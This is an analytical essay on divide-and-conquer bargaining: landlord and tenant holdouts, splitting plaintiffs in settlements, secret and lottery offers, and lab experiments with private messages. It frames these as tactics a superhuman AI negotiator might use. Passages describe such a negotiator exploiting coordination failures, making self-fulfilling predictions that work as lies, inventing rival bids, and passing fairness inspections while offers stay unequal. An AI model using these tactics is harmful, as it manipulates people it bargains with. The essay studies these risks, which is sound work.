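A negotiator with no rivals may still have a reason to leave people something if it expects to deal with them again. In Thompson's model of a superintelligent AI that humans cannot escape, people produce less when the AI takes more, so a patient AI takes only part of what they make. If the AI doesn't care about the long term, people can threaten to produce only enough to live on, and the AI does better by paying in advance for goods that don't exist yet. These limits depend on people being able to withhold future work, so they don't help someone making a one-time sale, such as a house.

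### More deals, and who gains from them

Defenders of tailored prices point to the buyer with a value of 40, who gets the item only if the seller can charge different prices. CCIA argues that personalized pricing is much like giving discounts to price-sensitive customers, who are often poorer and for whom each dollar saved matters more. Some of its members presumably stand to profit from the practice, but the argument still deserves an answer. It is even stronger when the item is expensive to develop. Suppose the seller must spend 150 before it can supply anyone, as a drug company does on research. A single price brings in at most 140, so the seller never develops the item. Offers at 90% of value bring in 189, which leaves the seller with a profit of 39 and gives the buyers a surplus of 21 that they would otherwise not have.

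The case against tailored offers is that one side keeps the gain. Dubé and Misra quote a 2015 report in which the US President's Council of Economic Advisers warned that differential pricing transfers value from consumers to shareholders and generally increases inequality. Their own results support this only in part. Customers lost more in total than the company gained, but personalized prices did better on a measure of welfare that gives extra weight to customers who get little.

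Both judgments depend on how good the negotiator is. In these examples, without a rival seller, buyers benefit from tailoring because the seller, whose estimates are rough, leaves a margin for error. A superhuman negotiator would need hardly any margin. With perfect estimates, the seller in the drug example earns 60 after costs, and the three buyers are as well off as if nobody had developed the drug.

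## Divide and conquer: when one party's acceptance weakens the others

Even a seller with perfect estimates can't leave buyers worse off than before, because buyers can refuse. Parties lose this protection when refusing leaves them with less because others have accepted.

### The consent example with public offers

Anna and Ben rent the two flats in an old house, and each has a lease worth 10 to them. The landlord wants to pull the house down and sell the site, which would bring in 15, but only if both tenants sign away their leases. If only Ben signs, Anna is left living above a cold, boarded-up flat, and her lease is worth only 2 to her. Ben's lease also falls to 2 if only Anna signs.

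The leases are worth 20 in total and the site only 15, so demolition would destroy 5 in value. If the tenants decided together, they would ask for at least 20 and the landlord would drop the plan.

Instead the landlord writes to both of them, openly offering Anna 10 and Ben 2. Refusing leaves Anna with 10 if Ben also refuses, but 2 if he signs. Signing gives her 10 whatever he does, so it is the safe choice. If she is indifferent, an extra penny would make her sign. Ben can see that Anna will sign and that his own lease will be worth 2 once she leaves, so he accepts 2.

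The landlord pays 12 and makes a profit of 3. Anna is no worse off, and Ben loses 8. The landlord tells no lies, and both tenants see both offers. Ben accepts so little because he can see that Anna's offer is good enough for her to take. The outcome can differ if the landlord makes its offers in private.

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) shows that when a negotiator commits to public offers, the waste comes from externalities on the parties' reservation values. Here, that externality is the fall from 10 to 2 in the value of staying when a tenant is left alone. If a tenant left alone still had 7, the landlord would have to pay 17 and would abandon the deal. The harmful deal is profitable only if a tenant left alone has less than 5.

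To do this, the landlord has to estimate what each lease is worth with and without a neighbor. But it has some room for error, because it could offer Anna 11 and Ben 3 and still make a profit of 1.

### Equal offers, and whether the tenants trust each other

Suppose the law requires the landlord to offer both tenants the same amount, and the landlord offers 2 each. There are now two equilibria. Both tenants may sign if each expects the other to, since signing is then as good as refusing, but if each expects the other to refuse, both refuse and keep 10. A landlord that could steer them toward signing would get both leases for 4.

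*Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines two prohibitions on a negotiator. One stops it from steering the parties to the equilibrium it prefers, and the other stops it from offering them different contracts. The landlord's cheapest way to get both signatures under each combination of these prohibitions is as follows, assuming that tenants it cannot steer will both refuse whenever that is a better equilibrium for both.

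| | Offers may differ | Offers must be equal |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord can steer the tenants | 4 (2 and 2) | 4 (2 and 2) |
| Landlord cannot steer them | 12 (10 and 2) | 20 (10 and 10), so no deal |

In this example, the two prohibitions stop the demolition only when combined. They would still allow a worthwhile demolition, since a site worth 25 would cover payments of 20.

In general, the effect of the prohibitions depends on whether a party becomes more or less eager to sign when others sign. Anna becomes more eager, because at an offer of 6 she loses 4 by signing if Ben stays but gains 4 if he goes. Segal finds that the prohibitions reduce total trade in cases like hers. If parties become less eager, the prohibitions have little or no effect. Suppose Ben's departure would give Anna the garden and raise the value of her lease to 13, and Anna's departure would do the same for Ben. The landlord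 would have to offer each of them 13, so the offers would already be equal, and each would sign without needing to know what the other did. Segal also finds that both prohibitions typically reduce waste.

A landlord can benefit from tenants' failure to coordinate without any steering, which may make this hard to prevent. Suppose Anna has no idea what Ben will do, so she assumes an even chance that he signs. Refusing is then worth 6 to her on average, so she accepts 6. If Ben reasons the same way, the landlord gets both leases for 12 with equal offers, and the house comes down after all. An equal-terms rule protects these tenants only if they have good reason to trust each other.

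### Who gets the good offer

Since Anna and Ben are in the same position, the landlord could have paid Ben 10 and Anna 2 instead. In *Contracting for Coordination*, a lecture that covers Segal's work, Halac (2024) calls this kind of offer a ranking scheme. The negotiator ranks the parties and offers each just enough to make accepting worthwhile if everyone earlier in the ranking accepts and everyone later refuses. When each acceptance makes the others more willing to accept, the cheapest way to guarantee that everyone accepts is a ranking scheme, which pays identical parties different amounts.

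The order of the offers matters when the parties differ. In one of Halac's examples, a firm raises money from two investors, who have one and two units of capital and could earn a safe 10% elsewhere. The project has a one-in-three chance of success with one unit invested and a two-in-three chance with two, and it is certain to succeed with three. The firm pays a return only if the project succeeds. If it secures the larger investor first, it has to promise 15%, because that investor must be willing to invest alone. It can then promise the smaller one 10%, for a total return of 0.4 units. If it starts with the smaller investor, it has to promise 30%, and then 10% to the larger one, for a total of 0.5 units.

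*Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) finds the best order of parties for a large class of such problems. The negotiator makes acceptance the best choice for the first party whatever the others do, then for the second given that the first accepts, and so on. It ranks the parties by weight, lowest first. In a network whose members benefit from one another's participation, a member's weight is how much it values the others' participation divided by how much they value its participation. The negotiator therefore starts with members whose participation matters a lot to the others but who care little whether the others participate. Perhaps surprisingly, the number of links a member has does not affect the order.

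Chan also proves that this scheme is best whether the negotiator expects the worst about how the parties will coordinate or is only moderately pessimistic. In the model, the negotiator knows everyone's payoffs and makes its offers in public.

### Offers that depend on what the other party does

So far the landlord has offered each tenant a fixed sum. Suppose it instead promises each tenant 10.01 for signing if the other refuses, and 2.01 if the other signs too. If Ben refuses, Anna gets 10.01 by signing and 10 by refusing. If he signs, she gets 2.01 by signing and 2 by refusing. Signing is better for her in both cases, and the same is true for Ben, so both sign and the landlord pays 4.02 in total.

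These offers are public and identical, so neither publishing them nor requiring equal terms would help the tenants. Chan notes that in most models of this kind, a negotiator who can make one party's contract depend on another's choice can easily take the parties' whole surplus, but that many real negotiators can only make separate contracts. Software that handles every contract could easily track such conditional terms, though a court might refuse to enforce them.

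Segal (1999) finds that a negotiator who can base its deal with one party on messages from the others will bring about an efficient outcome, while threatening anyone who deviates with the harshest possible punishment. An efficient outcome can still be bad for the parties. In the house example, it is efficient to leave the house standing, but the landlord can charge each tenant 8 to stay by threatening to pay the other tenant 10 to leave if one refuses. The landlord collects 16, more than it would get for the site, and the tenants are left with 2 each.

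The threat works only if the tenants believe it. Carrying it out would cost the landlord 10 and bring in nothing, so a landlord that could not commit itself in advance would back down. This landlord would gain a lot from the ability to make credible commitments, which Clifton lists among the things AI may change.

### One defendant and many plaintiffs

Lawsuits create a similar externality because plaintiffs who go to trial together can share the cost. In *Plaintiffs Exploiting Plaintiffs*, Rutkowski and Stremitzer give an example in which two plaintiffs would win a total of $6 at a trial that costs $4. If both go to trial, each nets $1. A plaintiff who goes alone wins $3 but pays the whole $4, for a net loss of $1. The defendant can offer one plaintiff slightly more than $1 and the other almost nothing. The better-paid plaintiff settles, and the other no longer has a case worth bringing.

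Che and Spier (2007), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement*, work this out for any number of identical plaintiffs. If *N* plaintiffs have total damages *D*, each wins *D*/*N* at trial, and those who go to trial split a fixed cost *C*. The defendant numbers the plaintiffs and offers plaintiff *i* what a member of a group of *i* would net at trial:

*D*/*N* − *C*/*i*, or nothing if this is negative.

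The last plaintiff gets as much as if everyone had gone to trial, so has no reason to hold out. The others then face a trial with one fewer person to share the cost, and the same reasoning applies to each of them in turn.

Plaintiffs get less as a group when there are more of them, even if the total damages and costs stay the same. With total damages of $6 and total costs of $4, a single plaintiff gets $2, while the combined payment is $1 for two plaintiffs, 67 cents for three and 46 cents for twelve. As the number of plaintiffs grows, the combined payment approaches 38 cents and about two thirds of them get nothing.

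Talking to one another is not enough to prevent this. Che and Spier assume that any group of plaintiffs will reject their offers together if every member would gain by doing so. No group rejects the defendant's offers, because at least one member of each group is already getting as much as they could by refusing with the others. Anna likewise has nothing to gain from joining Ben in a refusal.

The defendant does even better by approaching the plaintiffs one at a time, if none of them could afford to sue alone. In the two-plaintiff example, it offers the first nothing. If she refuses, it will pay the second $1 to settle, leaving her with a case not worth bringing alone. She may as well settle for nothing, and then the second plaintiff has no case worth bringing either. The threat is credible because, if the first plaintiff refuses, the defendant saves money by settling with the second. The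 landlord gains nothing from a single lease, so approaching Anna and Ben in turn would not by itself lower what it pays.

The plaintiffs don't gain by making the demands themselves, either. The defendant needs to settle with only one plaintiff to make the other's case fail, so the plaintiffs undercut each other until both ask for nothing.

A defendant who expects to pay these low amounts for accidents has less reason to prevent them. But Che and Spier also find that when two plaintiffs have private information about their damages, dividing them leads to fewer trials and so saves legal costs. They do not claim to know which effect is larger. In *Settlement with Multiple Plaintiffs*, Spier (2002) considers a defendant with too little money to pay everyone, where one plaintiff's settlement may either raise or lower what the other can expect at trial.

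### What the parties can do among themselves

Ben loses 8 if the house comes down, so he could pay Anna to stay. If he gives her 1, she ends up with 11 and he keeps 9, and both do better than under the landlord's offers. Che and Spier show that such side payments restore what the plaintiffs would get by acting as one. But this requires that Ben know what Anna has been offered, and that she can't take his money and then sign anyway.

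The parties can also agree that either everyone accepts or nobody does, which gives the person with the worst offer a veto. Anna and Ben would each veto any offer below 10, so the landlord would have to pay 20 in total. A third remedy is a binding promise to reject any offer that treats the parties unequally. The plaintiffs could make this promise themselves, or a court could impose it. The promise works in the model because plaintiffs who get equal offers that are too low will refuse together. Anna and Ben would likewise need to trust each other to refuse low offers.

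Equal treatment also fails if the defendant makes its offers in sequence. Suppose it must give the second plaintiff whatever the first accepted, and it offers the first nothing. If she accepts, it owes the second nothing. If she refuses, there is no accepted offer to match, so the defendant can pay the second plaintiff $1 to settle, leaving the first without a co-plaintiff. The rule applies only after an acceptance, a gap that also matters for MFN clauses. Giving every party a veto would close the gap, provided that no settlement took effect until all had agreed.

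Organizing the parties creates another risk. *Plaintiffs Exploiting Plaintiffs* also shows that, depending on how the settlement talks are structured, plaintiffs can exploit one another as well as be exploited by the defendant.

### Bribes, penalties and sabotaged communication

In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009) look for a common structure in cases ranging from labor law to imperialism. They start with two games in which the players would benefit from cooperating, then add an outsider whom that cooperation would harm.

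One is the Stag Hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a hare alone. Cooperation is best if everyone can be trusted, but the hare is the safe choice. Anna and Ben are in this position when the landlord offers each 6, because refusing together gives them 10 but signing guarantees 6. The other game is a Prisoners' Dilemma played repeatedly by the same people. In each round a player gains by betraying the other, but both are worse off if both do it. The landlord's conditional offers of 10.01 and 2.01 create a single round of this game. If the tenants expected many such offers, each could refuse for fear of losing the other's cooperation later, but they can give up their leases only once.

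The outsider's tactics include bribes, penalties and sabotaging communication. Anna's 10 is a bribe in this sense. A landlord could penalize tenants who stayed by turning off their heating, or sabotage communication by keeping tenants from talking to each other.

Posner and colleagues also discuss when dividing people benefits society. Competition authorities divide cartels by promising leniency to the first member who confesses, which leaves the others worse off if they stay silent.

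Merck's 2007 settlement of the mass litigation over its painkiller Vioxx is a less clear-cut case. The agreement required participating lawyers to recommend it to all their eligible clients and, as far as legal ethics allowed, to stop representing those who refused. A plaintiff who held out while the others accepted therefore risked having to find a new lawyer and continue with fewer people to share the costs. Merck used a common formula to value claims, so this was closer to penalizing refusal than to bribing a few chosen plaintiffs. The plaintiffs had acted together mainly through their lawyers, and the agreement required those lawyers to help break up any group that held out.

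## What secrecy adds, and when it works against the negotiator

The landlord got Anna and Ben out of the house for 12 by writing to both of them openly. That plan relied on Ben seeing Anna's offer, so the landlord might not have done as well in secret.

Secrecy makes no difference in the price example, which has no externality. A buyer who can only accept or refuse will pay up to 70 for something worth 70, whether or not the price is public. With an externality, a party has to guess what the others will do before it can tell what refusing is worth.

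### The secret cut

Suppose the landlord sends sealed letters, and both tenants expect the same offers as before, 10 for Anna and 2 for Ben. Anna's letter offers her only 2. Her response depends on what she now thinks Ben was offered. The simplest assumption is that she still thinks he was offered 2 and will sign. The economists McAfee and Schwartz, who also studied nondiscrimination clauses, called this assumption passive beliefs. If Ben is going to sign, refusing leaves Anna with a lease worth 2, so she may as well sign too. Ben hasn't seen her letter and signs as expected, so the landlord saves 8.

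The landlord would always make this cut, and tenants who understood its position would know that, so offers of 10 and 2 are no longer an equilibrium. Two equilibria remain, leaving aside those in which somebody acts at random. In the first, each tenant expects the other to refuse, so each wants 10. The landlord would have to pay 20 for a site worth 15, so the house stays up and the tenants keep their 20. In the second, each tenant expects the other to sign, so both sign for 2 and the landlord pays 4.

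The landlord could be sure of a profit of 3 with public offers, but with private offers it gets 11 or nothing, depending on what the tenants expect of each other. A landlord that could steer the tenants would get both leases for 4 with public offers as well, so even the 11 isn't a benefit of secrecy. Segal shows that, in general, a negotiator that can choose among the equilibria never does better with private offers than with public ones under passive beliefs. Private offers have to meet the same conditions for acceptance, and they must also leave the negotiator with no wish to change any of them in secret.

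A persuasive negotiator might not need the tenants to be in equilibrium. If Anna thinks Ben will sign with probability *p*, refusing is worth 10 − 8*p* to her. If Ben thinks the same about her, the two leases cost the landlord 20 − 16*p*. The demolition is profitable if that is less than 15, which happens when *p* is above 5/16, or about 31%. So the landlord doesn't have to convince either tenant that the other is almost certain to sign. If *p* is 90%, the landlord pays only 5.60 for both leases.

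### When the negotiator has a party to spare

Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017) give the general result in *Private contracting with externalities*: divide-and-conquer offers can arise in equilibrium when offers are public, but not when they are private and the parties have passive beliefs. They apply this to settings including settlement talks, labor relations, input licensing and the adoption of new technology.

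*Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, a companion presentation by Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2015), describes a seller that wants to keep a rival out of its market. The seller asks customers to sign contracts not to buy from the rival, which will enter only if enough customers remain free. Suppose there are ten customers and the rival stays out if at least five sign. Each customer who is free to buy from the rival gains 12 if the rival enters, and the seller earns 10 from each customer if the rival stays out.

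With public offers, the seller can pay five customers 12 each and the others nothing. Each of the five knows that his refusal would let the rival enter, so he won't sign for less than 12. The seller pays 60 to protect profits of 100, and the customers who got nothing lose 12 each.

With private offers and passive beliefs, the seller would save money by offering a penny to each of the five customers who expected nothing. Each of them believes that the other five have signed for 12 and that the rival will stay out whether or not he signs, so he takes the penny. The seller then no longer needs the five expensive customers. It is tempted to replace the well-paid parties, whereas the landlord, who needs both tenants, would cut Anna's pay.

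Secrecy stops the seller from keeping the rival out by compensating half of its customers, but the seller may still keep the rival out without paying anyone. If all ten customers expect the others to sign, none of them can let the rival in by refusing alone, so all ten may sign for nothing. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer show that this equilibrium exists whatever the customers would infer from an unexpected offer.

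They also consider customers with wary beliefs. A wary customer who gets an unexpected offer assumes that the seller made it deliberately and gave the other customers whatever offers would then suit the seller best. This seems a better description of how people would interpret an offer from an AI system that calculates everything, since a customer with passive beliefs treats the surprise almost as a mistake that affects only their own offer. Divide and conquer still fails in the exclusion example when customers have wary beliefs.

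Wary beliefs do make a difference in the house example. Suppose Anna will refuse anything below 10 and the landlord knows it. If she is wary and gets an offer of 2, she concludes that the landlord expects her to refuse. One lease alone is useless to the landlord, who would then have no reason to pay Ben to leave. She therefore expects Ben to stay, and refuses. Since the landlord can't gain by cutting her offer, her suspicion makes the offer of 10 credible, and Ben loses his home as a result. Private offers of 10 to Anna and 2 to Ben can therefore survive, although wary beliefs allow other divisions as well.

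Miklós-Thal and Shaffer suggest several reasons why sellers might still pay some customers and not others. One customer may be big enough to bring the rival in on its own. The seller may also make a binding public announcement, or publish a rule about who qualifies for payment, such as a minimum quantity. A negotiator that wants to divide and conquer may therefore have good reason to make part of its plan public.

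### The supplier that can't promise to hold back

The best-known case in which secrecy hurts the party making the offers involves a supplier and competing shops. Suppose a supplier with no costs sells crates of wine to two shops in the same town. The price customers will pay per crate is 24 minus the total number of crates on sale. Revenue is highest at twelve crates, which sell for 12 each and bring in 144. The supplier would like to charge each shop 72 for six crates, which would leave the shops with no profit and give the supplier the full 144.

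If the offers are public, this works. If they are private, then once the first shop has bought its six crates, the supplier and the second shop can do better together by trading nine crates instead of six. Fifteen crates are then on sale, the price falls to 9, and the second shop's wine brings in 81 instead of 72. The first shop paid 72 for wine that brings in only 54.

The first shop can anticipate this and won't pay 72. Under passive beliefs, each shop buys eight crates for 64, and neither the supplier nor a shop can gain by secretly changing the quantity. The supplier makes 128, which is 16 less than with public offers, and wine drinkers pay 8 a crate instead of 12.

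*Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) uses this problem to explain why a supplier that is already a monopolist might buy one of its customers. Selling everything to a single shop doesn't solve the problem, because that shop knows the supplier could sell more to its competitor afterwards. A merged firm shares the shop's losses, so it has no reason to undercut it. An enforceable promise of exclusivity would also work, but Hart and Tirole point out that a shop may struggle to monitor what the supplier ships to others. Even if it could, an outsider might buy the goods and pass them on to the competitor.

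All of this depends on passive beliefs. If shops instead hold what economists call symmetric beliefs, a shop that is offered nine crates assumes that its competitor has been offered nine as well, so it expects a price of 6 and will pay only 54. The supplier then has nothing to gain from the secret deal, and it can sell twelve crates for 144 even in private.

Martin, Normann and Snyder (2001), in *Vertical foreclosure in experimental markets*, tested the theory with people. In the version with independent shops, one participant played the supplier and two played shops for ten rounds. Each round, the supplier made each shop a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a quantity and a total payment. The firms would earn the most together by selling two units, while the theory with secret offers and passive beliefs predicted four. As the theory predicts, public offers helped suppliers limit output to the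 most profitable level. But some behavior fitted neither passive nor symmetric beliefs, so Martin and colleagues extended the theory to let different shops hold different beliefs. A negotiator facing real people probably can't assume they will all interpret a surprising offer the same way.

They also point out that a supplier that deals with the same shops repeatedly might build a reputation for restraint. A negotiator that expects to be around for a long time would then lose less from secrecy.

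### Who benefits when the negotiator can't commit

The supplier and the landlord both lose the power to commit when their offers become private, but this affects everyone else quite differently. In the wine example, the supplier and the shops together make less money. In the house example, demolition destroys 5 in value, and private offers mean that nobody may sign.

Segal traces this to where the externality falls. With private offers, waste comes from the harm or benefit to parties at the efficient outcome, which the negotiator can't commit to compensate them for, rather than from the effect on a party that refuses. A shop cares how much wine its competitor buys only if it has bought some itself, so secrecy makes things worse for the firms. Anna loses 8 if Ben leaves while she stays, but nothing if she has already sold her lease. Segal finds that in symmetric cases like hers, a negotiator's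 inability to commit can raise the total surplus. He puts the seller with exclusive contracts in the same group and concludes that legal limits on the negotiator's ability to commit would be an improvement there.

This result weakens the case for publishing every offer, since publication could help the landlord carry out a harmful plan. But Segal counts only the gains of the people who negotiate, and he notes that his recommendations may reverse when a deal affects outsiders, such as the customers who buy the shops' wine.

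### Hiding who comes first

So far the negotiator has been free to choose each private offer as it likes. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) studies a more powerful negotiator, a firm that can commit to a lottery over offers. Workers know the lottery's odds and their own offer, but not what their colleagues drew. In this setting, secrecy does help the firm.

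Two workers each have one task on a project that succeeds only if both tasks get done. A worker who makes an effort, which costs him 3, always completes his task, while one who doesn't completes it half the time. The firm can't see who makes an effort, so it pays each worker a bonus if the project succeeds. A worker who is sure that his colleague will make an effort needs a bonus of 6 to do the same, because his effort raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%. A worker who thinks his colleague won't make an effort needs 12, because his own effort raises the chance only from 25% to 50%.

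If the firm offered both workers a bonus of 6, there would still be an equilibrium in which both shirk because each expects the other to. To rule this out with public offers, the firm pays one worker 12, so that he works whatever the other does, and pays the other 6. This is a ranking scheme like the landlord's offers of 10 and 2, and it costs 18, plus a small amount to break ties.

Now suppose the firm tosses a coin to decide whether the first worker's bonus is 12 or 6, and doesn't tell the second worker the result. The second worker knows there is at least an even chance that the first is working, so a bonus of 8 is enough to make him work. Since the second worker will work for 8, the first will work even when his bonus is 6. The average cost is 9 for the first worker and 8 for the second, or 17 in total.

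The firm can save a little more by making it hard for either worker to tell whether he comes first or second. It draws a number from 1 to 100, gives it to a worker chosen by coin toss, and gives the next number up to the other. A worker with the number 1 knows that he comes first and gets 12. A worker with 101 knows that he comes second and gets 6. Anyone with a number in between can't tell whether his colleague's number is higher or lower, and gets 8.

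The worker with number 1 works in any case. A worker with number 2 knows there is an even chance that his colleague has number 1, so he works for 8. A worker with number 3 knows this, so he works too, and the same reasoning continues up to 101. Both workers nearly always get 8, and the average cost is 16.02. With more numbers, the average cost would approach 16.

The firm saves money because extra confidence in a colleague lowers a worker's necessary bonus most when the worker has none. Going from no confidence to even odds lowers the bonus by 4, from 12 to 8, but going from even odds to certainty lowers it by only 2. The firm therefore does best by giving both workers some confidence instead of making one certain and leaving the other with none.

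This scheme also removes the discrimination that comes with a public ranking. Halac and colleagues show that when offers are private, treating identical workers unequally costs the firm money. If the workers differ enough, the firm goes back to a fixed order. In this example, that happens once one worker's effort costs more than four times as much as the other's.

Equal pay here lowers the two workers' combined pay from 18 to 16. The one who would have got 6 gains 2, and the one who would have got 12 loses 4. Halac and colleagues note that this can change if workers dislike risk, because similar bonuses then have a value of their own.

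The firm also loses the whole advantage of secrecy if workers can show each other proof of their offers. In equilibrium, everyone reveals their terms because the others would interpret silence in the least favorable way, so the firm does no better than with public contracts. Halac and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why many employers forbid their staff to discuss pay. A ban on comparing offers may therefore be a sign that secrecy is profitable, even if the offers look fair.

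### The same lottery for the tenants

The landlord could also use numbered letters. A tenant with number 1 gets 10, a tenant with number 101 gets 2, and everyone in between gets 6, which is what refusing is worth at even odds. Both tenants sign, by the same chain of reasoning, but the landlord still pays 12 on average. A tenant's price always falls by 0.08 for each extra percentage point of confidence that the other will leave, so the landlord has to pay Ben whatever it saves on Anna.

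The lottery would still be useful to a landlord that wanted to look fair, because an inspector who opened one pair of letters would find equal offers 98 times out of 100. Yet these offers guarantee both signatures for 12, while a landlord that openly offered equal terms and couldn't steer the tenants would have to pay 20. The chain depends on the two rare unequal draws, so an inspector would have to see the rules of the lottery to understand why the tenants signed.

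The tenants must also believe that the landlord ran the lottery honestly. If the landlord could choose the numbers, it would be tempted to send both tenants the letter with the lowest payment, and they would have to guess again. A human landlord would find it hard to prove the lottery was honest. An AI system might prove it by letting both tenants inspect the program that assigns the numbers, if they could also check that the landlord ran only that program.

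This difference in commitment explains much of the apparent conflict between Segal's result and that of Halac and colleagues. Li (2026), in *Contracting against a Non-contractible Outsider*, separates the two meanings of private contracting in the same way. In Segal's sense, privacy means the negotiator can't commit to terms that others see, while for Halac and colleagues it means the negotiator commits to terms and then hides them.

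The other difference is whether the negotiator must guarantee the outcome. Segal lets it pick the equilibrium it prefers, so it never has to pay to rule out the others. Halac and colleagues require it to guarantee the outcome even if the parties expect the worst of each other. Li shows that this requirement can matter even without a lottery. In his model, one party receives an offer and an outsider doesn't. For example, the party could be a firm negotiating with a union, and the outsider could be the non-union workers the firm could hire instead. A negotiator that can pick the equilibrium never does worse with a public contract than with a private one, but a negotiator that has to guarantee the outcome sometimes does better in private, because ruling out bad equilibria with a public contract costs extra. Since Li's outsider never gets an offer, this doesn't settle what happens when a negotiator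 makes secret offers to everyone.

### Lies that come true

Nobody in these models believes anything false in equilibrium. The parties may not know one another's offers, but they understand the negotiator's incentives and correctly predict its average behavior. Segal's negotiator and the seller with exclusive contracts communicate only through their offers, while the firm with the numbered letters hides information but describes its lottery truthfully. The models therefore can't be used to estimate how much a negotiator could gain by lying to people who believe it.

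They do help show which lies would be hard to resist. The wine supplier would like to tell the first shop that the second is getting only six crates. The shop has no reason to believe it, because a supplier that planned to sell the second shop nine would say the same thing. If the shop did believe it, the supplier would have even more reason to break its word.

The landlord is in a stronger position because it doesn't need to claim that anyone has already signed. It can confidently predict to each tenant that the other will leave, and if both believe it, both leave. Such a prediction would be hard to punish as a lie, since it would turn out to be true. Invented rival bids are different because believing in another bidder doesn't create one.

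A prediction that both tenants will stay would also come true if they believed it. But in the sealed-letter version only the landlord speaks to both tenants, so nobody makes that prediction unless Anna goes upstairs and talks to Ben.

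## Private messages in bargaining experiments with people

Whether Anna would go upstairs, and what she would say to Ben, depends on how people behave when they can talk. Economists have studied this in the laboratory, mostly with a game that Baron and Ferejohn published in 1989 as a model of bargaining in legislatures. A group has to divide a sum of money. A randomly chosen member, the proposer, suggests a division, and everyone votes on it. If a majority accepts, the money is divided that way. If not, the sum usually shrinks, a proposer is again chosen at random, and the group votes again.

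The proposer is in the negotiator's position for one round, and the other members are the parties. Suppose five people have 250 tokens to divide and lose 20% of them after each rejection. If a proposal fails, each member can expect a fifth of the remaining 200 tokens, so each has a reservation value of 40. The proposer needs only two votes besides their own, so they give two members 40 each, give the other two nothing and keep 170. In theory, letting the members talk first doesn't change this outcome, because they can all work out the reservation value and no promise is binding.

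Everyone sees the proposed division before voting. The game therefore tests private messages, not private offers.

### Bidding for a place

Agranov and Tergiman (2014), in *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, ran this version with UCLA undergraduates, who played 15 games in a new group each time. In some sessions, the players could only propose and vote. In others, any member could also type messages to another member, several members or the whole group until the proposer submitted a division.

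In the last five games, proposers whose first proposal passed kept an average of 110 tokens without messages and 144 with them. Practice alone did not produce this increase, since players who went through 30 games without messages were still giving proposers only about 105 tokens in the second half. The effect of messages was a surprise because earlier experiments with pairs of people had found that talking made the split more equal.

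Part of the increase came from proposers learning what members would accept. In theory all members have the same reservation value, but in practice people differ in the least they will accept. Some students said they would vote for 30 tokens, others wanted 75, and the most common figure was 50. A proposer who can't ask has to offer enough to satisfy a fairly demanding voter. When messages were allowed, at least one member named an amount in 93% of the conversations in the last five games. Members usually raised the subject themselves, and they accepted 96% of the offers that met their stated amount.

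The rest came from competition. Members who named one of the two lowest prices in the group were much more likely to get a share. Once Agranov and Tergiman controlled for this ranking, the price itself made no clear difference. Members the proposer left out tended to ask for less in the next game. Stated prices fell by about 10 tokens between the second game and the last.

The buyers in the price example would want to hide how much they could pay, because the seller had an item for each of them, but these students volunteered their lowest price because the proposer had only two places to fill. Almost 90% of the messages about prices were private, although the students could have written to the whole group.

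The proposers needed little skill for this. They were students picked at random, no better informed or more persuasive than the other members. Members lowered their price during a conversation in only about 5% of games, and proposers did not try to push prices down by claiming that another member would accept less. A superhuman negotiator could also estimate the price of a member who kept quiet, or invent a rival bid. It might get more than the theoretical 170, since a proposer who found two members willing to vote for 30 each would keep 190.

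### Redundant voters and broken promises

In Baranski and Kagel (2015), *Communication in legislative bargaining*, groups of three Ohio State undergraduates divided $30, which did not shrink if a proposal was rejected. The proposer needed one other vote, so in theory the proposer keeps $20, gives one voter $10 and gives the other nothing. In the main version, each voter could exchange private messages with the proposer but not with the other voter. Over the last five rounds, proposers kept an average of $19.00, compared with $14.60 without messages.

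In about half of the accepted deals, a voter led the bargaining, while in 29% the proposer pressed the voters for their lowest price. A voter often asked the proposer to give the other voter nothing, which left more for the proposer and that voter to share. Voters made this request half the time in the first round and 88% of the time in the second.

Proposers were wary of the cheapest bids. When both voters had named a price, proposers nearly always passed over a bid of $1 to $3 for the higher one, with good reason. A voter could name a tiny price to keep the other out, then reject the proposal and hope to become the proposer. Voters still rejected 17% of the offers that matched their stated price exactly, compared with 9% of those slightly above it and 40% of those below it. Voters kept their promises more often at UCLA, probably because a rejection there cost the group a fifth of its money.

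Baranski and Kagel also ran a version in which the voters could write to each other privately and anyone could write to the whole group. Proposers now kept $17.60, though the drop from $19.00 could be due to chance. In the last five rounds, voters tried to organize a joint refusal 42% of the time. They usually planned to reject the proposal and then split the $30 equally between the two of them. Most of these plans failed because one voter accepted the offer on the table, which averaged $12.10.

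This was less of a betrayal than it looks. The plan paid each voter $15 only if one of them was randomly picked as the next proposer, a two-in-three chance. It was therefore worth $10 on average, plus a third of whatever the old proposer would give them if picked again, so an offer of $12.10 was about as good. Like the landlord with Anna, the proposer only had to make one party a good enough offer.

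*The Timing of Communication and Retaliation in Bargaining* (Baranski and Haas, 2022), a partial replication with students at New York University, found a much weaker effect. Proposers kept $14.60 without messages and $15.40 with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.064). When players could also message one another during the vote, proposers kept $14.80. Messages before the proposal did raise the share of agreements close to the theoretical split, from 10% to 36%. Overall, there is good evidence that private messages can help a proposer, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

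Proposers in this experiment risked retaliation if their proposals were rejected. In groups with messages, the next proposer gave the failed proposer about $1.50 on average and gave a former voter about $13. Without messages, the gap between the two was about $5. A negotiator that keeps its position after a refusal doesn't face this punishment, so these experiments may understate how much it could take.

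The sums were also small. The 250 tokens at UCLA were worth $5, and the players in New York and Ohio were paid for only one or two of their rounds. People with a home or a wage at stake might refuse more low offers, but they might also be more afraid of being left out. Baranski and Kagel add that their players met only once and had no policy interests to defend. They suggest that people who dealt with each other repeatedly might bargain less harshly and lose more by breaking a promise.

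### Taking away the private channel

In private messages between proposers and voters, the New York players mentioned giving one voter nothing in about 75% of rounds. In messages to the whole group, they mentioned this in fewer than 2% of rounds and equal treatment in 27%.

In *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman (2016) tested a ban on private messages. When players could choose between public and private messages, those competing for favors from whoever had power made their deals in private. Requiring all messages to be public reduced this competition and led to more equal outcomes.

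Public bids could have made the competition fiercer instead, because everyone can see the price to beat, as in an open auction. Perhaps people are embarrassed to propose cutting someone's share to nothing when that person can read the message. If so, the effect may not carry over to software that bargains on people's behalf.

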